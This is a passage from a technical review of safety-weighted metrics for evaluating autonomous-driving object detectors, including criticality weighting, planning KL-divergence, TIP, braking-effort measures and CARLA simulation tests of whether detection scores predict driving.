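Those counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because weighting by criticality mostly rearranged detectors that were nearly tied. Ceccarelli and Montecchi published full scores for a few settings, which were among those where the rankings changed most. In the published setting with 4 m matching, the best detector by AP (0.889) fell to third on critical average precision, but the top three were within 0.003 of each other on that metric. Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings of all nine detectors was still 0.90. With 0.5 m matching, the two camera-based detectors were far behind the seven lidar-based ones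 and stayed at the bottom in every setting.

A changed ranking is also not necessarily a better one. In a later paper, *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested whether using criticality improves planning. They removed objects with low predicted criticality before the planner received them, and scored the plans with PKL, which measures how far a plan departs from the one made with true objects. PKL improved in most cases, substantially for three of the six detectors and only slightly for the others. However, they used only 10 of the 150 validation scenes and searched for each detector's best limits and thresholds on those same scenes, which would produce some improvement by chance. The best limits also varied widely between detectors, from 5 m to 50 m for distance. The experiment is some evidence that criticality is useful for choosing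 which uncertain detections a planner should use, but it did not test whether critical average precision picks the better detector.

### Zones from which a collision is possible

A vehicle that looks harmless on its current course may swerve or change speed. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) therefore ask whether any combination of steering and acceleration by that vehicle and the ego vehicle could make them collide before the ego vehicle stops. If so, the other vehicle is inside the safety zone and an error about it is critical. They want the zone to include every dangerous object, and accept that it will also include some harmless ones.

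Their worked example requires that no phantom vehicle (one that is detected but doesn't exist) cause the ego vehicle to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A solver works backwards in time from all the positions in which the vehicles touch and stores the result on a grid with five dimensions: the other vehicle's relative position ahead and to the side, its relative heading, and the two vehicles' speeds. Computing the grid takes under four minutes, and checking one object against it takes about 5 milliseconds.

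The zone's shape depends on the other vehicle's heading, which makes it much more selective than a circle. A detector tested on nuScenes produced 4,644 phantoms, and Topan and colleagues found 35 of them, or 0.75%, inside the zone. A circle with the ego vehicle's stopping distance as its radius contained more than 300. The circle also missed 13 of the 35, including a stationary phantom facing the ego vehicle that could in principle have driven into its path.

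If fewer than one phantom in a hundred matters, precision mostly counts errors that make no difference. But the 0.75% comes from one detector, and Topan and colleagues scored each frame on its own. A phantom that appears in a single frame may never reach the planner under a rule like the four-frame one in Schreier and colleagues' system. The zone is also complete only if the car using the detector reacts within 0.5 s and can brake at 3.5 m/s². The paper doesn't cover missed objects, pedestrians or cyclists, and it leaves closed-loop tests to future work.

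The zones are complete, but they include too much. They ignore kerbs, barriers and other traffic, so a car behind a central barrier can be "critical". A follow-up by the same group, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, acknowledges that the zones are typically larger than necessary and proposes splitting them up by manoeuvre. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes an alternative by Lyssenko and colleagues, who assume that the automated vehicle stays in its lane and use a map to limit where it can go. The resulting zone is smaller but fails if the car has to swerve.

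### Weighting by the harm to people

Unlike the weights so far, the safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; a repost of their 2020 conference paper) depends on who would be hit and how badly they would probably be injured. The score starts from ordinary measures of errors and box overlap, with stricter demands on nearby boxes. For missed objects that will come closer than a safe following or passing distance, the metric estimates the impact speed, then multiplies the frame's score by a factor for the worst case: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. A further factor lowers the score if the system is slow to detect objects that have come too close.

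In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false positives, giving it a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision would follow, and the safety score was 0 because the cyclist would probably die.

The score sometimes ranks detectors differently from mAP. On KITTI recordings, Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). In a simulated motorway scene, RRC found only 4% of objects, the fewest of the three detectors, but had the highest safety score (0.19). The score is less convincing for a simulated country road, where RRC had a recall of 14% and a safety score of 0.79, which Volk and colleagues label "very good". They explain that the scene held only two objects, one of them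 too far away to matter. That may justify the score for this scene, but it doesn't show that a detector with such low recall is reliable.

In December 2025, some of the same researchers and others from their university published a successor, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). It scores object detection and lane detection together, because an error in one can change the importance of an error in the other. Missing a car in the next lane matters little if the ego vehicle knows where its own lane is, but it can be fatal if a lane error sends the vehicle into that lane.

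For objects, EPSM multiplies criticality by severity. Criticality depends mainly on the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet on their present courses. It is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds, and close to 0 at four seconds. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 m of the car gets the maximum criticality. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian, the model gives about a 34% chance of serious injury at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h. The most dangerous object counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, so that one fatal miss still lowers the score noticeably when there are many easy detections.

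The lane score depends on how far ahead and how accurately the system detects the lane, and on whether an error would lead into oncoming traffic. A power mean then combines the object and lane scores, giving more weight to the worse one. If object detection scores 1.0 and lane detection 0.5, a plain average would be 0.75, but EPSM gives 0.56. A final adjustment lowers the result if the system misses an object inside the lane it detected, and raises it slightly if the missed object is in a neighbouring lane and the system has located its own lane reliably.

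Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 accident scenarios. In one, an undetected car approaches from the left, and EPSM's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over the 28 frames before the collision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all scenarios, the mean F1 score for objects was 0.974 and the mean EPSM score was 0.552, but the gap shows little because the two scores use different scales. A statistical sensor model generated the detections, so the test didn't compare how EPSM and F1 rank real detectors. They also report that safety and accuracy scores gave similar results in most scenarios.

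The verbal labels for scores show how much these metrics depend on their designers' choices. Volk and colleagues called a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries", while in EPSM the same range is "bad, low probability of minor injuries".

### Late detections

A benchmark normally compares a detector's output with the labels for the frame it processed, however long the processing took. On the road, the scene changes during that time. If a detector takes 200 milliseconds and the ego vehicle is closing on a stationary car at 14 m/s, then by the time the box is ready, the car is 2.8 m nearer than the box indicates.

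Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed streaming accuracy, a metric that penalizes this delay. At every frame of a video, the benchmark scores the system's most recently finished output against that frame's labels. *StreamYOLO* (2022) gives the example of a slow detector whose output for the first frame is ready only when the third arrives. The benchmark scores that output against the third frame's labels, and the detector never processes the second frame.

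On street video at 30 frames a second, average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 38.0 in the ordinary evaluation to 6.2 in the streaming one. Li and colleagues raised it to 17.8 by tracking objects, forecasting where they would be when the computation finished, and choosing which frames to process. Simulating unlimited computing hardware raised it only to 20.3. The best streaming results came from a compromise between speed and accuracy, so a slower detector that leads the ordinary ranking can lose to a faster one with less accurate boxes.

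Streaming accuracy accounts for delay but not for the other factors that make errors dangerous. It gives every object the same weight and penalizes delay according to how far an object's box has shifted in the image. A car crossing from the side shifts quickly, but one straight ahead in the ego vehicle's lane grows larger while staying in much the same place, so its late box may still count as a hit. Yet as the braking example showed, a fifth of a second can determine whether the ego vehicle can stop behind that car.

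### Braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues return to the braking formula and use it to define separate metrics, in physical units, for missed objects and phantom detections. They track each error over time, so a car that a detector misses for 16 seconds counts as one event rather than hundreds.

For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest braking rate the formula gives at any moment while the object goes undetected. The full version also accounts for the object's acceleration, and the result is capped at 10 m/s². In one recording, the detector BEVFusion missed a car directly in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 s. The gap between the two vehicles closed slowly before both stopped, and the MDR was 2.4 m/s².

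False Speed Reduction (FSR) scores a phantom by multiplying the average braking it would require by how long it lasts. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 s and required an average of 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 s, for an FSR of about 9.5 m/s. The longer phantom scores higher despite requiring gentler braking, which fits the idea that a planner can ignore a brief one.

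FSR multiplies the average deceleration a phantom requires by how long the phantom lasts, so it can be much larger than the speed a real car would lose. The highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. In a recording, the ego vehicle never reacts to the phantom, so braking is still required long after a real car would have stopped. FSR is inflated further because the average covers only the frames that require braking, while the duration covers all of them. For example, a phantom that lasts 10 s and requires braking at 2 m/s² for half a second has an FSR of 20 m/s, although that braking would slow a car by only 1 m/s.

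Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) instead measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. Two cars 1.8 m wide need their centres 2.3 m apart to pass with a half-metre margin. If the object is 0.3 m off-centre, the ego vehicle has to move 2 m sideways. With a collision predicted in 2 s and a reaction time of 0.3 s, it has 1.7 s to do so, which requires 2 × 2/1.7² = 1.4 m/s², a moderate swerve. For one missed car, the MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s² while the LEA was about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free, which LEA does not check.

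Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three systems: AB3DMOT, a tracker combined with a lidar detector; CenterPoint, which uses lidar; and BEVFusion, which uses lidar and cameras. These are the results for phantom cars, with FSR added up over all phantoms:

| | Phantoms, nuScenes | Total FSR, nuScenes | Phantoms, Argoverse 2 | Total FSR, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 56,614 | 5,315 m/s |
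| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 108,054 | 12,025 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 7,490 | 1,780 m/s |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but about 50% more needless braking, because its phantoms lasted longer. Choosing the system with fewer phantoms would therefore have meant a less smooth drive. On Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives, AB3DMOT had both fewer phantoms and less needless braking, so the two measures ranked the systems the same way.

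The nuScenes result is the exception in the paper. Kaul and colleagues compare the three systems on misses and phantoms, for cars and trucks, on both datasets. In seven of these eight comparisons, the error count and the total effort rank the systems in the same order. The two rankings always agree for misses. On nuScenes cars, for example, AB3DMOT had the fewest misses (3,252) and the lowest total MDR, and BEVFusion had the most (3,865) and the highest. The average MDR per missed car differed little between systems, so the total mostly reflected how many cars each one missed. Three systems provide only weak evidence, but this agreement fits the earlier suspicion that detectors tend to make similar kinds of errors.

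A more serious problem is that most of the "critical" misses were not in the ego vehicle's way. For cars on nuScenes, about 90% of the misses with an MDR of 4 m/s² or more were off its path, and their median distance to the side was more than 20 m. The braking formula uses only the distance ahead, and the filter meant to remove irrelevant objects kept 98% of the missed objects and 93% of the phantoms. This filter surrounds each vehicle's predicted position with an ellipse that grows over time to allow for possible acceleration and steering. It keeps a pair of vehicles if their ellipses overlap within 5 s, by which time each ellipse extends about 26 m to either side. A stricter filter, which checks whether the two vehicles would touch on their predicted courses, kept 2% of the missed objects and 1% of the phantoms. The set of errors that matter lies somewhere between these two results, and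 finding it probably requires a map of the lanes.

Kaul and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems remain informative because the same filter applies to every system. That would hold if each system's misses in the vehicle's path were proportional to its misses elsewhere, which they didn't test. They also take MDR's weak correlation with established measures of danger, such as time to collision, as a sign that it adds information, but scoring objects 20 m to the side as emergencies would also weaken the correlation. When they applied the stricter filter, the rank correlation between MDR and a simpler measure of required braking rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

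The results also depend on settings that Kaul and colleagues had to choose. They accepted every box with a confidence above 0.1, but the three systems calibrate confidence differently, so part of BEVFusion's advantage on phantoms may come from assigning lower confidence scores. They set the matching distance at 2 m, so a real car detected 2.1 m from its true position can receive a high MDR. The finding that 65% to 93% of errors fall below the critical level depends on the threshold they chose for that level.

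Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to search recordings for failures worth a closer look, not to replace closed-loop tests. An engineer who reviews the flagged cases one by one can dismiss an irrelevant car across the road in a few seconds, but no one removes such cases from a total used to rank detectors.

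## Metrics that pass detections through a planner

Planner-based metrics run a planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and score the detector by how much the result changes. Unlike a formula based on distance and speed, this method gives little weight to a car on the far side of a barrier, because that car doesn't affect where the ego vehicle can sensibly go. The metric's designers don't have to choose how fast importance falls with distance, or how many false detections are as bad as one missed object. Those weights, and any mistakes in them, come from the planner.

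### Planning KL-divergence

The best-known metric of this kind is planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues proposed to remedy the faults of mAP. Its planner is a neural network that outputs probabilities instead of a single path. The network receives three map layers (pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks) and the bounding boxes of all objects over the past 2 s. For each quarter of a second over the next 4 s, it estimates the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each cell of a grid. The grid has about 66,000 cells, each 30 cm wide, and extends from 17 m behind the vehicle's current position to 60 m ahead and 38.5 m to either side.

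The network is trained only on true objects, taken from the labelled boxes in a recording, and learns to give a high probability to the cells where the vehicle actually went. Philion and colleagues used each labelled car in the nuScenes training set in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave them 1.2 million trajectories.

Scoring a detector on one frame then takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the true objects. This gives a distribution p over the cells for each future moment.
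2. Run the same network on the detector's boxes. This gives a second distribution, q.
3. For each moment, calculate the KL divergence between the two, which is the sum over all cells of p × ln(p/q).
4. Add up the results for all moments.

The score for a dataset is the average over its frames. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect detector and no upper limit.

Suppose the grid has only three cells, all in the ego vehicle's lane, and a stationary car stands just beyond the last one. For one future moment, the network gives these probabilities:

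| Objects given to the network | Near cell | Middle cell | Far cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Stationary car ahead missing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Distant parked car missing | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With the car ahead missing, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 1.36 + 0 − 0.19 = 1.17. With the parked car missing, it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.65) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0 = 0.052 − 0.045 = 0.007. Under PKL, the first miss is therefore about 160 times as bad as the second. If the probabilities at the next moment are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 with the true objects and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 with the car ahead missing, that moment adds 1.46, bringing the total for the first miss to about 2.6.

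The simple formula rests on strong assumptions. Philion and colleagues start from the joint probability of where everyone on the road will be, and ask how it changes if only the ego vehicle's perception is faulty. They assume that all road users act on what they observe at the start and receive no new information for the next few seconds. Nobody can react to anybody else, so the joint probability is a product of separate ones. The factors for the other road users are the same whether the ego vehicle's perception is good or bad, so they cancel out of the ratio p/q. Philion and colleagues also assume that the ego vehicle's positions at different moments are independent given the initial observations, which turns what remains into a sum over moments.

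In real traffic, a driver whom the ego vehicle cuts off will brake and may prevent the crash. PKL leaves out this reaction, as well as the ego vehicle's own chance to correct itself when the detector finds the car it missed a few frames later.

Even so, PKL behaves sensibly in simple tests. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS barely depended on which five, but PKL got worse when they were closer or faster. The frame with the worst PKL for MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, contained a false detection directly in front of the ego vehicle. In the frame with the best PKL, the car was waiting at a traffic light, and the detector reported several pedestrians who didn't exist. Philion and colleagues note that those errors would matter for a robotaxi looking for its passenger.

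### Asking people which errors are worse

Philion and colleagues also compared PKL with human judgement. They showed crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two sets of detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%.

The researchers chose only scenes where the two metrics disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often the NDS ranking is wrong. They also created the errors artificially, by shifting the true boxes by around 10 cm, turning them by around 4°, dropping 5% of them at random and adding one phantom per frame. Real detectors don't miss objects at random. Both versions of every frame had one phantom, so the most visible difference between them was probably often the phantom's position, which mAP and NDS largely ignore.

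There were about ten responses per scene, so the 730 responses carry less information than 730 separate cases would. The workers were not experts. The survey called the car "Herbie", and comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" suggest that some workers mistook detection errors for collisions. The study is reasonable evidence that PKL matches ordinary intuitions about danger better than NDS does, at least for errors like these. It did not test whether the errors PKL penalizes lead to worse driving.

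### Re-scoring the nuScenes leaderboard

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues, including two of PKL's inventors, calculated PKL for every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all submissions, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45.

A correlation almost always falls when the comparison covers a narrower range of scores, an effect known as range restriction, so a weaker correlation among the top methods doesn't show that mAP stops tracking what matters once detectors are good. Suppose PKL follows mAP along a straight line, plus some random scatter. The correlation is then s/√(s² + e²), where s is the spread in PKL that comes from differences in mAP and e is the scatter. A correlation of 0.93 means that s is about 2.5 times e. With the same line and scatter, if the top methods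 differ in mAP only a fifth as much as the whole field, s falls to half of e and the correlation drops to 0.45. If they differ a third as much, it drops to 0.64.

The submissions' mAP ranged from 0 to at least 0.65, so the methods above 0.45 span roughly the top third of the range. Range restriction could therefore explain much or perhaps all of the fall from 0.93 to 0.47.

Because PKL and mAP correlate weakly among the best methods, a leaderboard that switched from mAP to PKL would reorder them. But the low correlation doesn't show which order is right, since adding random noise to mAP would also produce a metric that agrees with mAP over the whole field and disagrees at the top. Determining the right order requires measuring how well a car drives with each detector, which Schreier and colleagues later did in simulation.

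Guo and colleagues also split the results by driving conditions, and the results for night scenes were surprising. MEGVII and Noah use lidar, while MonoDIS uses cameras.

| | mAP, all scenes | mAP, rain | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, rain | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| MEGVII | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 2.52 | 1.22 |

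Both metrics got worse in rain. At night, mAP fell sharply but PKL improved for all three detectors, even MonoDIS, whose mAP was close to zero. Guo and colleagues suggest that the roads were emptier at night, particularly of pedestrians, so planning was easier and errors had less effect. Other splits of the data fit this explanation. MEGVII's PKL was 0.13 when the ego vehicle stood still, compared with 0.77 overall, and it rose from 0.20 in scenes with up to ten objects to 1.53 in scenes with 61 to 70.

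PKL thus mixes the quality of the detector with the difficulty of the scene. That is defensible, because missing an object on an empty road often does no harm. But a good PKL at night doesn't mean the detector works well at night, and missing a single pedestrian on a dark road could still be fatal. PKL comparisons are safest between detectors tested on the same scenes. In this table, both metrics rank the three detectors in the same order in all conditions.

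Two technical choices also affect the ranking. Unlike mAP, PKL needs a fixed list of boxes, so someone has to set a confidence threshold. Guo and colleagues chose the threshold for each class that gave the best balance of precision and recall, and Noah then beat MEGVII. When they accepted every car box regardless of confidence, MEGVII won, with a PKL of 1.35 against 2.02. They also reported the median over frames instead of the mean, to limit the effect of outliers. This makes the score more stable, but the outliers are the frames in which the plan changed most, so a detector that fails disastrously in one frame out of a hundred has almost the same median as one that never does.

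### Weighting errors by the cost of a plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, objected that the planner could cause a poor PKL score. A better planner might handle the same errors, and some detectors might work well only with certain planners. Their alternative uses the planner's goals without running the planner.

Many planners work by minimising a cost, which rises when the vehicle strays from its lane, brakes or steers hard, or comes close to others. Ivanovic and Pavone wrote down such a cost as a weighted sum of a few terms and estimated the weights from human driving in nuScenes, by finding the values under which the human drivers' choices looked close to optimal. They then calculated the gradient of the cost with respect to each object's position, meaning how fast the cost changes as the object moves. A large gradient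 means that a small position error matters to the plan. The new metric is an ordinary one with each object's error multiplied by a weight that grows with its gradient:

weighted score = average over objects of [weight(gradient) × error]

In the simplest example, another vehicle approaches head-on, and two forecasts of its path are equally far from the true path. The forecast that veers towards the ego vehicle has a gradient of 0.90, the one that veers away has a gradient of 0.21, and the true path has a gradient of 0.57. A forecast's weight in this example is 1 plus any amount by which its gradient exceeds that of the true path, so the first forecast gets a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of 1.

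For detectors, Ivanovic and Pavone tightened the matching rule instead. They divided the nuScenes matching distance by 1 plus the gradient, so a 2 m limit for an unimportant car becomes 1 m for a car with a gradient of 1. MEGVII's average precision for cars fell, which they interpret as a sign that it makes errors likely to affect planning. However, a stricter rule can only lower the score, and they tested only one detector, so we can't tell whether the rule would change the ranking of detectors. The rule also doesn't penalise an undetected car more heavily in the ego vehicle's lane than in a car park, because the car counts as a miss at any matching distance.

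A gradient describes the cost only near one point, so it can misjudge large detection errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the gradient method ranks two errors in the wrong order. The cost of being d metres from an object is 1/d. If the detector places an object at 0.9 m instead of 1 m, the method estimates a change in cost of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the actual change is 0.111. If it places an object at 2.5 m instead of 2 m, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, but the actual change is 0.1.

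### Errors that can change a decision

Li and Yang, of the self-driving company QCraft, model a planner that gives each action a utility for each possible state of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In their framework, a perception error matters if it changes the difference in expected utility between the best action and the alternatives.

Their main example has a cone somewhere across a road 6 m wide, which can be divided into six strips of 1 m. The ego vehicle is 2 m wide and will drive over the two middle strips. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in its path and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. The advantage of driving on over braking is therefore +5 if the cone is in one of the four outer strips and −5 if it is in one of the two middle ones:

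| Strip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of the cone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected probability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of driving on | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Planning-critical part of the error | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Multiplying the error by the advantage in each strip and adding the results gives −5 − 5 = −10. The planner's preference for driving on falls from +5 to −5, so it brakes for no reason. Only the part of the error that lines up with the advantage row causes this change. Li and Yang call this part the planning-critical error, and here it moves the cone from outside the car's path to inside it. The rest, the planning-invariant error, concerns only which outer or middle strip the cone is in. Measured by sum of squares, a third of the error is planning-critical.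 If the detector had placed the cone in strip 6, it would have been 5 m off, but the preference would still be +5 and the whole error would be planning-invariant.

Li and Yang's metric, TIP, is the largest drop in preference across all the actions the planner considered. It compares how the planner values its options, whereas PKL compares where the car is likely to go. They argue that a change in the car's behaviour is a weak sign of how serious an error is. A phantom cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while a slightly misplaced real one may cause a small swerve that still ends in a collision. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, an error that makes the planner switch sides changes the path a great deal but does no harm.

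PKL can also exaggerate differences when the car should stay where it is. Suppose the network assigns 95% probability to staying put and 5% to creeping forward when given the true objects, but 99.99% and 0.01% when given the detected ones. The car waits either way, but the KL divergence is 0.26, over thirty times that of the missed parked car in the earlier example. This happens because the ratio p/q becomes very large in cells where q is close to zero. Li and Yang found real scenes where such unlikely cells dominated the score.

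TIP's ratings are sometimes debatable. In one test, two phantom vehicles stood on either side of the ego vehicle, which drove almost exactly as it would have without them. PKL was close to zero, but TIP indicated a serious error because the planner assigned a high cost to passing so close. That may be a useful warning of a near miss, but there was nothing wrong with how the car drove. In another test, a car with a stopping distance of about 30 m failed to detect a stationary vehicle ahead. TIP rated the miss as worst at 30 m, because at 20 or 25 m a collision was unavoidable even with perfect detection. But detection would still have mattered at 20 m, because braking over that distance would have made the impact much less severe.

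Li and Yang also ran a human study, which improved on the PKL study by using errors from a real perception system and ten drivers as judges. On 258 pairs of scenes where metrics differed on which was worse, the drivers agreed with TIP over NDS by 82% to 18%, over the inverse-distance AP of Deng and colleagues by 66% to 34%, and over PKL by 61% to 39%. Yet when Li and Yang scored three whole detectors, NDS, PKL and TIP all ranked them in the same order, since differences on individual scenes can disappear when scenes are averaged. Only inverse-distance AP gave a different order, because it did not penalise one detector's poor speed estimates.

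A different result favours the planner-based scores. Over 15 rounds of training one detector, NDS tended to keep rising, but PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh. The later rounds may have mainly fixed errors that didn't affect the plan.

### PKL and the criticality model compared

If PKL and the geometric metrics both measure danger, they should agree. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which two of them had created and which weights objects by distance, closest approach and time. They ran one detector, SSN, on 894 nuScenes frames and combined the criticality-weighted precision and recall into one score per frame.

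The rank correlation between this criticality score and PKL was only 0.32, rising to 0.41 in frames with at most four cars. In these sparse frames, the correlation was 0.60 when the researchers deleted correctly detected cars near the ego vehicle and 0.20 when they added phantoms instead. PKL was more sensitive to phantoms, and the criticality score to misses.

In one frame, the two metrics ranked a pair of detectors in opposite order. The ego vehicle is turning right at a junction while two cars pass in front of it. The detector PointPillars reported two phantoms almost directly in front of the ego vehicle. SSN had the better criticality score, 0.96 against 0.69, but PointPillars had the better PKL, 0.7 (close to perfect) against 3.7. PointPillars' PKL rose to 20.7 after the researchers added one more phantom. When they removed the nearest car from SSN's detections, SSN's PKL improved from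 3.7 to 3.3.

Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that the metrics offer different perspectives and should be used together. That is true if each captures a real part of the danger, but two noisy metrics would also show low agreement. The correlations are between scores for single frames of one detector, so they don't show whether the two metrics would rank detectors differently.

### The planner's own faults

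Ivanovic and Pavone's objection is hard to dismiss when a detector can lose an important car and get a better score. PKL's planner is rather crude. Its most likely position was on average 1.27 m from where the car actually went, and it picked the right cell 19% of the time. It isn't given the route, so at a junction it can't determine whether the car should turn left or right. It was also trained only on perfectly labelled boxes, so it may react badly to slightly jittery ones that a production planner would smooth out. When Guo and colleagues surrounded the ego vehicle with phantom cars 3 m away, PKL was 217 with ten phantoms and 179 with thirty.

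Such faults would matter less if all planners reacted to detection errors in much the same way. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Benchmark* by giving the same detections to two published planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner. Each planner drove for 16 s at a time through recorded traffic that didn't react to it. A drive succeeded if it had no at-fault collision, departure from the road, rule violation or needless stop. The detections came from three detectors, each used both as released and after adaptation to the test car's cameras.

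| Objects given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| Position-embedding detector, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| Position-embedding detector, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| Anchor-sampling detector, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
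| Driving-stack detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Driving-stack detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |

Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six imperfect detectors than with the true objects. PKL gives its best score to detections that lead to the same plan as the true objects, so with this planner a detector would score best by reproducing the worse driving that came from the true objects.

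Which detector is best also depends on the planner. Across the six versions, the rank correlation between the two planners' success rates is only 0.26. The correlation of plain mAP with success is 0.70 for PDM-Closed and 0.60 for Diffusion Planner. In this small sample, mAP predicted each planner's success better than the other planner's results did. Many of the differences are only a point or two, and Zhu and colleagues didn't calculate PKL or TIP, so this is not a direct test of those metrics. But the results suggest that a public benchmark built on one planner could mislead people who use another.

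Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, found the same dependence in single decisions. They compared a detector at low resolution with the same detector at a higher resolution, which takes more compute. Across several datasets and planners, switching to the higher resolution worsened 34% to 62% of the decisions whose outcome score changed. In one frame, the higher-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed but wrongly placed it in the ego vehicle's path, and the controller braked hard. The switch affected the scores of two different driving systems on 79 frames. On 40 of these, it helped one system and harmed the other, about as often as if its effects on the two were unrelated.

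They also checked whether the effect on a single decision predicts the effect on later safety. In 70 simulated cases where the switch changed the safety result over the following 8 s, the single-decision score correctly predicted the direction of the change 57% of the time, with a 95% interval from 41% to 73%. That is compatible with guessing, which is a problem for any metric that scores one plan at a time, however good the planner.

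Li and Yang accept that scores depend on the planner and say that only scores from the same, well-tested planner should be compared. This is hardly a drawback for a company evaluating detectors for its own vehicle, because it wants to know which errors its own planner can't handle. QCraft's planner had averaged about 111 miles per human intervention in city traffic, which makes its scores more credible than those from a network trained on nuScenes alone. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses the dependence on the planner deliberately. Its method inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's input to find where an object would change the planner's action, and then directs the detector to those regions. When the regions were computed for the planner in use, the method detected braking episodes about as well as a detector that processed the whole image, while processing 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer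 pixels.

For benchmarks that serve many planners, some recent work has returned to geometric metrics. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes Planning-aware Average Precision, which involves no planner. It leaves out hidden objects and rejects a box if its nearest surface is too far beyond that of the real object, because this error can make the car stop too late, whereas a box that is too close usually makes it stop early. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also applies simple geometric rules to ordinary boxes, and checks the resulting metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

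## Whether detection scores predict driving in simulation

The most direct way to test whether a detection score predicts driving performance is to run one driving system with different detectors and check whether it drives better with those that score better. Schreier and colleagues did this in 2023 with their modular system in the CARLA simulator.

### Sixteen detectors, one planner

The researchers trained eight lidar detectors of different designs and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training. The rest of the car stayed the same. Its planner, a neural network called PlanT, got the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the detectors only had to detect other road users. Each version drove the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark, which are about 1.5 km long and run through dense traffic in six towns.

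The two measures of driving are the CARLA driving score and the total number of collisions. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation, so a car that completes 80% of a route with a factor of 0.6 gets 48 points.

The researchers calculated three perception metrics, which were mAP with KITTI's 70% overlap rule, average orientation similarity (a version of mAP that also rewards accurate headings), and NDS with a single matching distance of 1 m. They added two planner-based metrics, which measure how far PlanT's waypoints shift when it gets perceived objects instead of true ones. Average displacement is the mean shift across waypoints, and final displacement is the shift at the last waypoint. The table gives the absolute values of the Pearson correlations across the sixteen detectors, with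 95% intervals based on the sample size in brackets.

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 (0.62–0.95) | 0.907 (0.75–0.97) |
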